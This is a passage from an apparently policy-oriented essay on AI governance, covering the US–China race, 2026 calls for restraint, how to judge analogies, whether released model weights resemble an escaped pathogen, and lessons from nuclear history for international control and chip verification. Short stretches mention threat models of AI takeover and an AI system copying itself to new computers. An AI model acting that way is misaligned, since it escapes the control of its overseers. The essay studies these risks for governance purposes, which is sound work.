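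They accept that racing could help safety research in some ways. Researchers learn more from studying stronger systems, and such systems might do some of the research themselves. But if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if a developer feels unable to stop when a model fails one. Some of the necessary work is political, such as agreeing on how to prevent a war over AI, and a faster computer program can't do that on its own.

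The dangers of racing are not enough by themselves to defeat the case for it, even with the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use. They first describe the view of racing's supporters as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. After setting out the dangers, they lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They also rely on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races, and they remain unsure what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

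Rendall and colleagues ask whether the United States would use a lead in the way Aschenbrenner hoped. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to care enough about safety to slow down once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this concern in the Trump administration, which has said it wants "global AI dominance". A government whose goal is to win may keep using its lead to get further ahead.

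They also question whether there is a race to win. China's public statements and conduct don't clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost all claims that it is come from people linked to the United States. American companies benefit from these claims, which help them oppose regulation. If China isn't racing, an American sprint might lead it to start. But a government would have good reason to hide such a project, so public conduct is limited evidence, and China could change course quickly.

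American policy has been inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States loosened export controls on advanced chips, allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. But a newer rule, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster in November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing down competitors as part of racing, so by their definition this rule is a step towards a race.

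### Calls for restraint in 2026

Several events in 2026 give some evidence of the game that companies and governments think they are playing. In judging these events, it helps to separate statements, which companies and governments can reverse with little consequence, from binding restraint, which limits what they may build and lets someone else detect and punish a breach. Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise as a relatively weak commitment because whoever breaks it loses only credibility, and they think no realistic promise could outweigh a state's fear for its survival.

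On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People in an assurance game would want such tools because they could help each side confirm that the other was holding back. The companies themselves did not sign the letter, and it did not commit any of them to slow down.

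Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

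The plan's waiting period addresses the race most directly, because no company loses its place if every company has to wait. But a US law would not bind Chinese developers, and lawmakers or safety researchers might need much longer than two or three months. The plan would slow one especially dangerous step without ending the competition.

Critics attacked the proposals from two sides. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Safety advocates had complained in October that Anthropic's own draft bill was too weak. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, one that would have overridden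 some state laws.

The companies' support for common rules doesn't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a company wants rules so that it can trust its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, it wants them because it would otherwise be tempted to race even if its rivals held back. A leading company might also want rules to burden smaller competitors. An agreement that the companies could check but not enforce would help distinguish the two games, because they would keep it in an assurance game but break it in a prisoner's dilemma.

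Such an agreement would face legal problems in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. So companies may find it hard to assure one another that they will slow down, even if they would all prefer to.

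The US government has obtained commitments from AI companies, but none to slow down. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps follow from a voluntary accord that companies signed with Trump in September. Auditors could later help verify a limit on development if the companies accepted one. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, including a draft that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The news site Transformer noted in early December that none of the major proposals was yet law.

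Talks between the United States and China have also produced more statements than limits. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It might also build some of the confidence that rivals need in an assurance game, though it gives neither side a way to check what the other is developing.

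In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward. Even if both governments kept such an agreement, it would reduce the risk of an accidental war without slowing the development of superintelligence.

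Trump's view of the stakes also matters. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes this places a high value on winning and probably sees defeat as very harmful. It would take a greater danger to make him give up the chance of winning, and because he fears defeat, he would also need stronger proof that China was holding back. General agreement that AI is dangerous does not establish that the danger is that great or that China is holding back.

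Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

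Independent checks could become the most useful part of the compact, because a country in an assurance game needs evidence about its rivals more than promises from them. For the checks to work, inspectors would need access to the largest projects in both the United States and China, and countries would have to agree in advance how to respond if a project failed inspection. The proposal does not yet include either. Britain also has not bound its own developers first, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

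## What makes one risk a good model for another?

People often reason about AI by comparing it with something they know better. Yann LeCun compares it with jets, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with electricity, and many researchers of catastrophic risk compare it with nuclear weapons. These comparisons support different policies, so it matters which are sound and for what purpose.

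### How an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy uses a source case, which people know well, to draw a conclusion about a target case, which they know less well. If the two are alike in some ways and the source has a further feature, the target may have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

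The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such an argument. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, such as the moons, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences, such as Mars's much thinner air. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source case that nobody has yet been able to check in the target case. Reid's conclusion about life came from the neutral analogy, as it had to, because people wouldn't need the argument if they already knew whether the target case had the feature.

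Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy. Reid knew of no connection between having a moon and having life, so even ten moons would not have strengthened his case for life on a planet. The philosopher Mary Hesse, who developed Keynes's ideas in a 1966 book, therefore required a causal link between the known likenesses and the inferred feature. In 2010 Paul Bartha proposed two more flexible tests: the known likenesses must be clearly connected to the inferred feature in the source case, and no critical difference in the target case may break that connection.

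British court cases show how a single difference can matter more than many similarities. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable when a customer fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the product first. A court later applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but that similarity was irrelevant to liability.

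Hesse would reject an analogy if the two cases differed in any essential respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. A comparison with the same risk may therefore support one conclusion about AI but not another.

Some successful analogies fail Hesse's causal test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, including their colour, their crooked path and their ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve likenesses and the attraction to pointed metal, but he could test his guess, and he called for an experiment. Nobody can safely test a guess about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, so people who reason about one by analogy need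 a known mechanism more than Franklin did.

According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, a good analogy matches the relations between things, even if the things themselves look quite different. An influenza virus and a computer worm have almost no visible features in common, but each uses its host's machinery to make copies that spread to other hosts. A secret AI project in the desert would look like the Manhattan Project, but no one could tell from that resemblance alone whether it was dangerous.

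Matching relations is not enough either, because some similarities between two cases can weaken a conclusion and some differences can strengthen it. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. Yet the argument for life is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder.

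An analogy may also show only that an idea deserves investigation. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on superintelligence, collects historical parallels for thirteen risks. For the risk of a takeover it gives about fifteen, including Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and the spread of rabbits in Australia. Together they make it plausible that a more capable newcomer can displace a larger population, but they are much weaker evidence that AI would probably do so. Pizarro, for example, exploited a civil war and arrived after disease had weakened the population. To predict an AI takeover from his success, one would have to explain how much those conditions contributed and what would take their place.

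### How leaders have misused history

People tend to remember cases that look like the present one, whether or not they work in the same way. In *Analogy* (2025), Gentner describes an experiment in which people read about a situation and had to make a persuasive comparison. Each situation had the same underlying structure as the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when it didn't. Experts are better at recalling cases with the right structure, but only within their own field, and few people are experts in both AI and the history of nuclear weapons.

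In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to fight in Vietnam, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued that leaders use historical analogies to think as well as to justify decisions they have already made. American leaders repeatedly invoked Munich, the 1938 agreement in which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Khong's *Beware of Munich* (2021) quotes a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself while deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, which read "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned Johnson that the comparison was wrong.

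At a National Security Council meeting in July 1965, Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge compared staying out of Vietnam with the West's "indolence at Munich". According to American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy*, nobody present questioned the comparison, not even the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who often criticised other people's analogies.

The lesson of Munich also assumes that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938 and prevented the Second World War. Nobody knows whether that is true, so although Munich was famous, it was poorly understood on the point that mattered to Johnson. Khong points out that the assumption lets leaders fill in the outcome they want, which makes force look more likely to succeed.

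Khong says that historical analogies have generally misled policymakers. That may overstate the problem, since scholars have more reason to study a disastrous war than a quiet success. Johnson's government also worried about losing its allies' trust, so a better analogy might not have kept it out of the Vietnam War.

Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) describes a method that two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, proposed in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. Officials would write down what they knew about a situation, what was unclear and what they were presuming. When someone mentioned a historical parallel, they would list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. May advised them to keep talking until they had at least three of each.

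Neustadt and May applied this to President Harry Truman's response when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. Truman thought of Japan's attack on Manchuria, Italy's on Ethiopia and Germany's takeover of Austria, all in the 1930s. The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time* notes that the differences become much more obvious once you compare the local politics, the global situation and American politics in each case. Yet Neustadt and May supported Truman's initial decision to send troops, according to The New York Review of Books. A bad analogy doesn't support a decision, but the decision may still be right for other reasons.

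Their main success story was the Cuban Missile Crisis. President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered several parallels and dropped the less useful ones, such as the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade. They kept a comparison between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. He used it as a moral comparison, so the many military differences between Cuba and Hawaii hardly mattered. Careful reasoning in Washington can't fully explain the peaceful outcome, because Vasili Arkhipov also had to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

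A vivid source case can also make a danger look more likely than it is. In 1976, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza and began a mass vaccination campaign, as *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) recounts. They vaccinated more than 42 million people, but the pandemic never came, and they stopped in December because the vaccine might have been causing a rare neurological disease. They may still have been right to prepare, because even a small chance of another 1918 could justify a vaccine. But officials could learn from 1918 only how bad a pandemic might be, and they needed other evidence to judge how likely one was.

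Listing likenesses and differences slows people down, which is useful in a crisis, but May's rule of three does not test whether the items listed are relevant. Johnson could have listed three likenesses and three differences between Vietnam and Munich without learning whether withdrawal would lead to a wider war. Bartha's tests check which likenesses and differences bear on the conclusion.

### How metaphors steer AI policy

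A comparison can influence policy without anyone stating an argument. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon and the new electricity. He argues that these analogies affect what engineers build, which risks researchers study, which problems reach lawmakers, which solutions they consider and how courts apply the law.

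US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court that treats a chatbot as a kind of search engine might give its developer some of this protection, while a court that treats the chatbot as the author of its answers could hold the developer liable for them. Similarly, regulators who think of AI as a product may rely on product safety law, which doesn't address dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, including a possible loss of control.

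The effect of a metaphor may be modest. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the "virus" version put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health, but most still preferred tougher law enforcement. Opinions about AI may be easier to influence, because fewer people have settled views on it, but a study about crime can't show this.

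*Regulating AI* (2026) found that many reports by US state legislative committees used inconsistent metaphors for AI where they needed precise definitions. A committee that thinks of AI as the internet will tend to discuss open standards and data protection, and may never consider pandemics or loss of control.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) blames "the analogy trap" for the failure of existing AI policy. It argues that comparisons with ordinary tools lead lawmakers to overlook how AI systems shape society in ways that no individual controls. Yet its own title compares AI to an animal, which supports Maas's view that such comparisons are hard to avoid. He recommends asking what each metaphor emphasises, what it leaves out and which policies it favours, rather than looking for a single correct one.

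### Can a poor match still be useful?

The fullest study of one comparison, between AI and nuclear technology, is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University selected them from searches of academic databases and the web. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries.

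Critics of the nuclear comparison, including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart, all cited by Hatz, say that the two technologies are too different. They object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research on it. AI is also developing quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about its dangers.

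Hatz accepts these differences but finds that authors use the comparison in three ways that don't require a close match. They borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states, and they cite failed policies as warnings. They also consider a wider range of options, because governments once seriously discussed placing atomic energy under international control.

These uses require different degrees of similarity between the risks. Borrowing a concept requires very little, since someone can use the idea of deterrence to explain why it would not work for AI. A radical precedent shows that governments have discussed an ambitious proposal before, but it gives no reason to think that a similar one would succeed now, and most of the early nuclear proposals failed.

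To serve as a warning, a past case must resemble the present one more closely than Hatz's account suggests. One work she reviews attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early US proposal for international control of atomic energy, to Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance. The work concludes that rivals will reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. This argument from analogy works only if that suspicion caused the failure and governments today would react the same way. Differences that don't affect how governments react, such as uranium being a metal and AI being software, don't weaken the argument.

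The critics' list of differences needs the same scrutiny. AI is hard to detect, which is a serious objection to copying nuclear inspections. But this difference doesn't weaken the lesson that spies can steal a secret project's work, and may even strengthen it. Both sides sometimes discuss whether AI is like nuclear weapons in general, but that question has no useful answer until someone says which conclusion the comparison is meant to support.

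Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so her review would leave out a researcher who had studied the comparison and found nothing worth recommending. The review shows how authors use the comparison, but it can't show whether their advice is good, because almost none of it has been tested in practice.

### Six criteria

No single source proposes the following criteria. They combine the philosophers' tests with the lessons of Vietnam, Maas's warnings and Hatz's review.

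1. A stated purpose. People who use a comparison to predict something need a closer match than people who use it to introduce an idea.
2. A shared mechanism for the very feature inferred. Whatever produces the feature in the source case must also be at work in the target case.
3. No critical difference. Other differences can be ignored, however many there are, if they don't affect that mechanism.
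4. A well-understood source case. Historians must know why things turned out as they did, which they don't for the question of whether firmness would have stopped Hitler.
5. More than one source case. A single history may have turned on luck, and nobody can rerun it to find out.
6. The right stage of development. A lesson from the years before the first atomic bomb may not suit a technology that a billion people already use.

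*Deciding How to Decide* (2015) recommends that decision-makers rely more often on multiple analogies. Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses three, comparing AI's risks with those of nuclear technology, its effects on work with those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread with that of earlier computing. But several analogies strengthen a conclusion only if they all support it. Makrehchi's three mostly support different conclusions, so each conclusion still needs its own evidence.

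The right stage to compare may be hard to identify. Hatz found that earlier works looked mainly at the 1940s, while more recent ones often look at later treaties and regulation. She suggests that AI may change so fast that the most relevant comparison is out of date before researchers finish studying it.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases. The six criteria are compatible with his view if people treat them as questions to investigate. They do not add up to a score, and an analogy that meets five of them can still fail completely because of one critical difference.

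### Are released model weights like an escaped pathogen?

An AI model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. One argument against doing so is that released weights, like an escaped pathogen, cannot be recalled.

A developer or government deciding whether to allow the release of an AI model's weights can compare it to the escape of a virus and infer that nobody could undo the release. An escaped virus is hard to recall because it multiplies inside its hosts, who may infect others before anyone notices, so health officials can't find every copy. Weights are hard to recall for a similar reason. People can copy the file easily and privately, every copy works as well as the original, and nobody knows where all the copies are.

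A virus can reproduce without its host's consent, whereas a file of model weights stays where it is until someone copies it. This difference would be critical if nobody wanted the model, or if its developer withdrew it before anyone had downloaded it. It isn't critical for a powerful model that thousands of people have downloaded, because any one of them who keeps a copy can share it again.

An AI model's weights may be harder to eliminate than a pathogen once they have spread. Infected people usually recover or die, and a virus that finds no new hosts disappears. Health officials ended the 2003 SARS outbreak by finding and isolating patients. A file of weights lasts as long as someone keeps a working copy, even if nobody shares it for years.

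The same comparison supports some other conclusions and fails to support the rest.

| Conclusion about released weights | Why it is true of a pathogen | What is different about weights | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall them | Copies spread out of sight | People make the copies, which need not die out | Yes, after a wide release |
| Safety checks should come first | Later measures can't undo an escape | Nothing that affects this | Yes, if the model could do serious harm |
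| They will reach most people | Infection needs no consent | People must want the model and be able to run it | No |
| The danger will fade as people become immune | Infection can leave immunity | Using a model leaves none | No |
| A newer version will replace the old one | A new strain can displace an old one | Old files still work | No |
| Their spread is itself harmful | The pathogen causes disease as it spreads | Most copies may do no harm | No |

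The comparison is especially misleading about how fast weights spread. If each infected person infects two others, ten rounds of infection turn one case into about a thousand new ones, and ten more rounds turn those into a million. If a thousand people download a model and none of them shares it, there are only a thousand copies. The comparison with a pathogen would be much closer if an AI system could copy itself to new computers without help, but it would then apply to a runaway agent rather than to a stored file of weights.

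The comparison with pandemics is also weak on immunity. After a pandemic, people gradually build up resistance, and the virus goes on to cause seasonal illness. The descendants of the 1918 virus circulated in this way until another strain displaced them in the 1957–58 pandemic, according to Medical Xpress (2009). People do not become resistant to a cyberattack because a neighbour has suffered one. They have to repair the weaknesses that an AI model can exploit, and an old model remains as capable as when it was released.

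Comparing AI with software security leads to a more hopeful conclusion. When researchers publish a flaw in a program, its makers can usually fix it, so openness has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers. Maas warns against assuming the same for AI, because some of the weaknesses AI can exploit are in society and are much harder to repair. For example, no one can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice the way a company can patch a web browser in days. Whether the danger fades after a model is released therefore depends on what the model can do, and we can't determine that from either source case.

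Nuclear material is a poor comparison for released AI weights. Makrehchi points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases the weights. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues support controls on AI chips but say that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A leaked film is a better second comparison. Studios can remove it from popular websites, but they can't delete it from every private computer. The film supports the same conclusion as the pathogen, for much the same reason, without the fear that the word "pathogen" causes.

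The right comparison also depends on the stage of an AI model's release. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through a website, it can withdraw the model or change its safeguards. At that stage, the model is best compared to a pathogen in a secure laboratory, and the main concern is theft.

The surviving conclusions give developers good reason to test a model before they publish its weights, since they cannot recall them afterward. These conclusions do not show that any particular model is too dangerous to publish. To judge that, a government needs evidence about what the model enables people to do, such as a trial of whether it helps beginners with laboratory work. The government must also weigh what researchers and small companies would lose if they could not use the model freely, a loss that does not arise when a laboratory keeps a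 deadly virus locked up.

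## How well do nuclear weapons serve as a model for AI?

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons draw different lessons. Some conclude that scientists should keep dangerous discoveries secret, some that the world needs an agency to inspect AI projects, and others that rivals will deter one another. Each conclusion depends on a different part of nuclear history, so each should be tested separately by asking what happened, why it happened, and whether the same cause is present in AI.

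### Warnings and secrecy before the bomb

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd realised that neutrons might start a chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a bomb, but he already saw the military danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) gives the conclusions of a study Katja Grace did for the institute on what his foresight achieved. Szilárd correctly predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any that existed. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, either to hide it or to interest the military, but the patent did neither.

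Secrecy became much harder after the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. In the previous six years only two physicists had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Once fission was public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Szilárd persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie refused, and in April 1939 his team published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject. According to Grace, the team's paper led several governments to start nuclear programmes.

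Secrecy in nuclear research failed because the next discovery had become easy to make, and one refusal to keep quiet was enough to reveal it. Both conditions exist in AI, where many companies and universities work on the same problems and any of them may publish.

Some narrower secrets lasted longer. Szilárd persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly, so they relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Soviet physicists published the correct result in 1940, but the Germans apparently missed it. Grace thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, though the project fell far behind mainly for other reasons. An AI company might also delay a rival by withholding a particular method, but it couldn't count on the rival making a similar mistake.

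Szilárd also tried to warn politicians. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium, but it achieved little. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the next three years, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that. Mark Oliphant, a physicist who flew from Britain to find out why the Americans had not responded to British research, deserves much of the credit for the increase. The head of the US committee had filed away the British report without showing it to his scientists.

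The warning also did harm in another way. Szilárd and Einstein feared a German bomb, but *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a large project in 1942. It argues that their fear mainly sped up a dangerous technology, and that American fears of a Soviet lead in missiles did the same in the late 1950s. A government that hears AI could end the world also learns that AI is powerful, and may try to build it first. The lesson applies directly to AI because both nuclear cases arose from poor information about a rival.

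### How long can a country keep its lead?

Soviet spies learned a great deal about the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, even though it was one of the most secret projects of the war. They also had sources in Britain. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of British research at about the time American scientists received it. By the end of the war Soviet spies had collected perhaps 10,000 typed pages. Ord cites estimates that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its own bomb.

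Efforts to keep the bomb secret also revealed information about it. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a report on the project, then removed one sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the editions and found the sentence, which described a reactor problem that the Americans had meant to hide.

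Ord concludes that even an AI project as secure as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos would lose key ideas to rivals within two months to two years. A developer therefore shouldn't build a very powerful system first and rely on its lead for time to make the system safe. Ord expects spying to work well in future, particularly against companies in peacetime, despite the objection that the Soviet Union was unusually well placed to spy because it was an ally of the United States and many Western scientists sympathised with communism.

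The inference is probably stronger for AI than for the bomb. In October 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949 because it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A spy who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product, and the spy's government needs only enough chips to run it.

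### Why did international control fail?

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that the United States eventually give up its atomic monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan. Oppenheimer and the other experts who drafted it thought inspections alone would not work. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize them all if the system broke down. Countries could run their own power stations on uranium treated to make it useless for bombs. Scientists at the time wrongly thought such treatment was possible.

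The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations that June, telling delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Baruch Plan threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and barred any country from using its Security Council veto to prevent it. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have seen the results and withdrawn before giving up much. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. He said the plan required it to give up both at once.

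The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States refused because it was the only country with atomic weapons. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

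Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced several obstacles, each serious enough to defeat it. The Soviets suspected that it would preserve American dominance. They also already feared attack, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed too much about the Soviet Union. Many American officials didn't want to give up the bomb because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

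Some of these causes also apply to AI. A treaty that opened China's data centres to inspectors before America's would meet the same objection as Baruch's survey. But only America had the bomb in 1946, whereas American and Chinese AI are probably months apart, according to critics cited in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). Two countries at a similar level can more easily make concessions of equal value at each stage. Inspectors might also need to visit only large data centres, which would expose less than a search of the whole Soviet Union would have.

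In another respect, AI is a harder case for international control. Politicians considered the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to control atomic energy internationally because a world war had just ended and the destruction of Hiroshima was widely known. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that future technologies may not cause visible harm before governments need to control them.

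The Baruch Plan's failure is therefore good evidence against lopsided proposals, but it does little to show that every proposal would fail. It was a single negotiation, and personalities mattered. Baruch changed the earlier plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it.

### Why did the Non-Proliferation Treaty become possible?

Governments later achieved more with narrower aims. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, a 2026 essay on superintelligence, suggests that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The main nuclear example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had them promised to pursue disarmament.

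The treaty responded to a widespread fear that many more countries would build nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, and that many others would follow as costs fell. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate tacitly and, from 1965, to hold serious talks. Four of the eight countries, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, have never built a nuclear weapon.

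According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The treaty restricted other countries much more than the superpowers, which also lost little by leaving the balance between them as it was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but they see no similar limit to the strategic value of better AI.

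The treaty is therefore a reasonable model for an agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, since the United States and China both have reason to fear an engineered virus. It is a poor model for an agreement between them to stop developing superintelligence, because each would give up something that might still bring it a large advantage.

Even the narrower agreement on AI would be harder to achieve than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 a country that wanted a bomb had to build most of an industry first. Today anyone can download AI models that are only months behind the best ones, so an agreement would have to take effect before developers released the most dangerous models.

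AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises another objection, which is that AI has no clear threshold like the one between having a nuclear weapon and not having one. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. This is a strong objection to a treaty about "advanced AI" in general, but a weaker one to a rule about a single dangerous ability, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a virus, if researchers can test for that ability reliably.

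### Are AI chips like uranium?

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Governments declare their material. Inspectors then measure it, compare it with the records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council but can't punish anyone. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

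Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have called for a similar agency for AI. Several nuclear experts have advised against copying the nuclear system too closely, according to CIRSD, an international policy centre.

Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs a material that is difficult to produce and can be measured. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that fuels a uranium bomb, and separating it took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, compared with about 8% for all the scientific work. Advanced AI has a similar bottleneck, because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues therefore consider chips easier to govern than data or algorithms, which have no physical form.

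Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, but engineers can design them to help inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a chip could measure how long signals take to reach it from several known places, which would show roughly which country it was in. It could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed its licence. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification and concluded that inspecting AI need not be harder if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in time.

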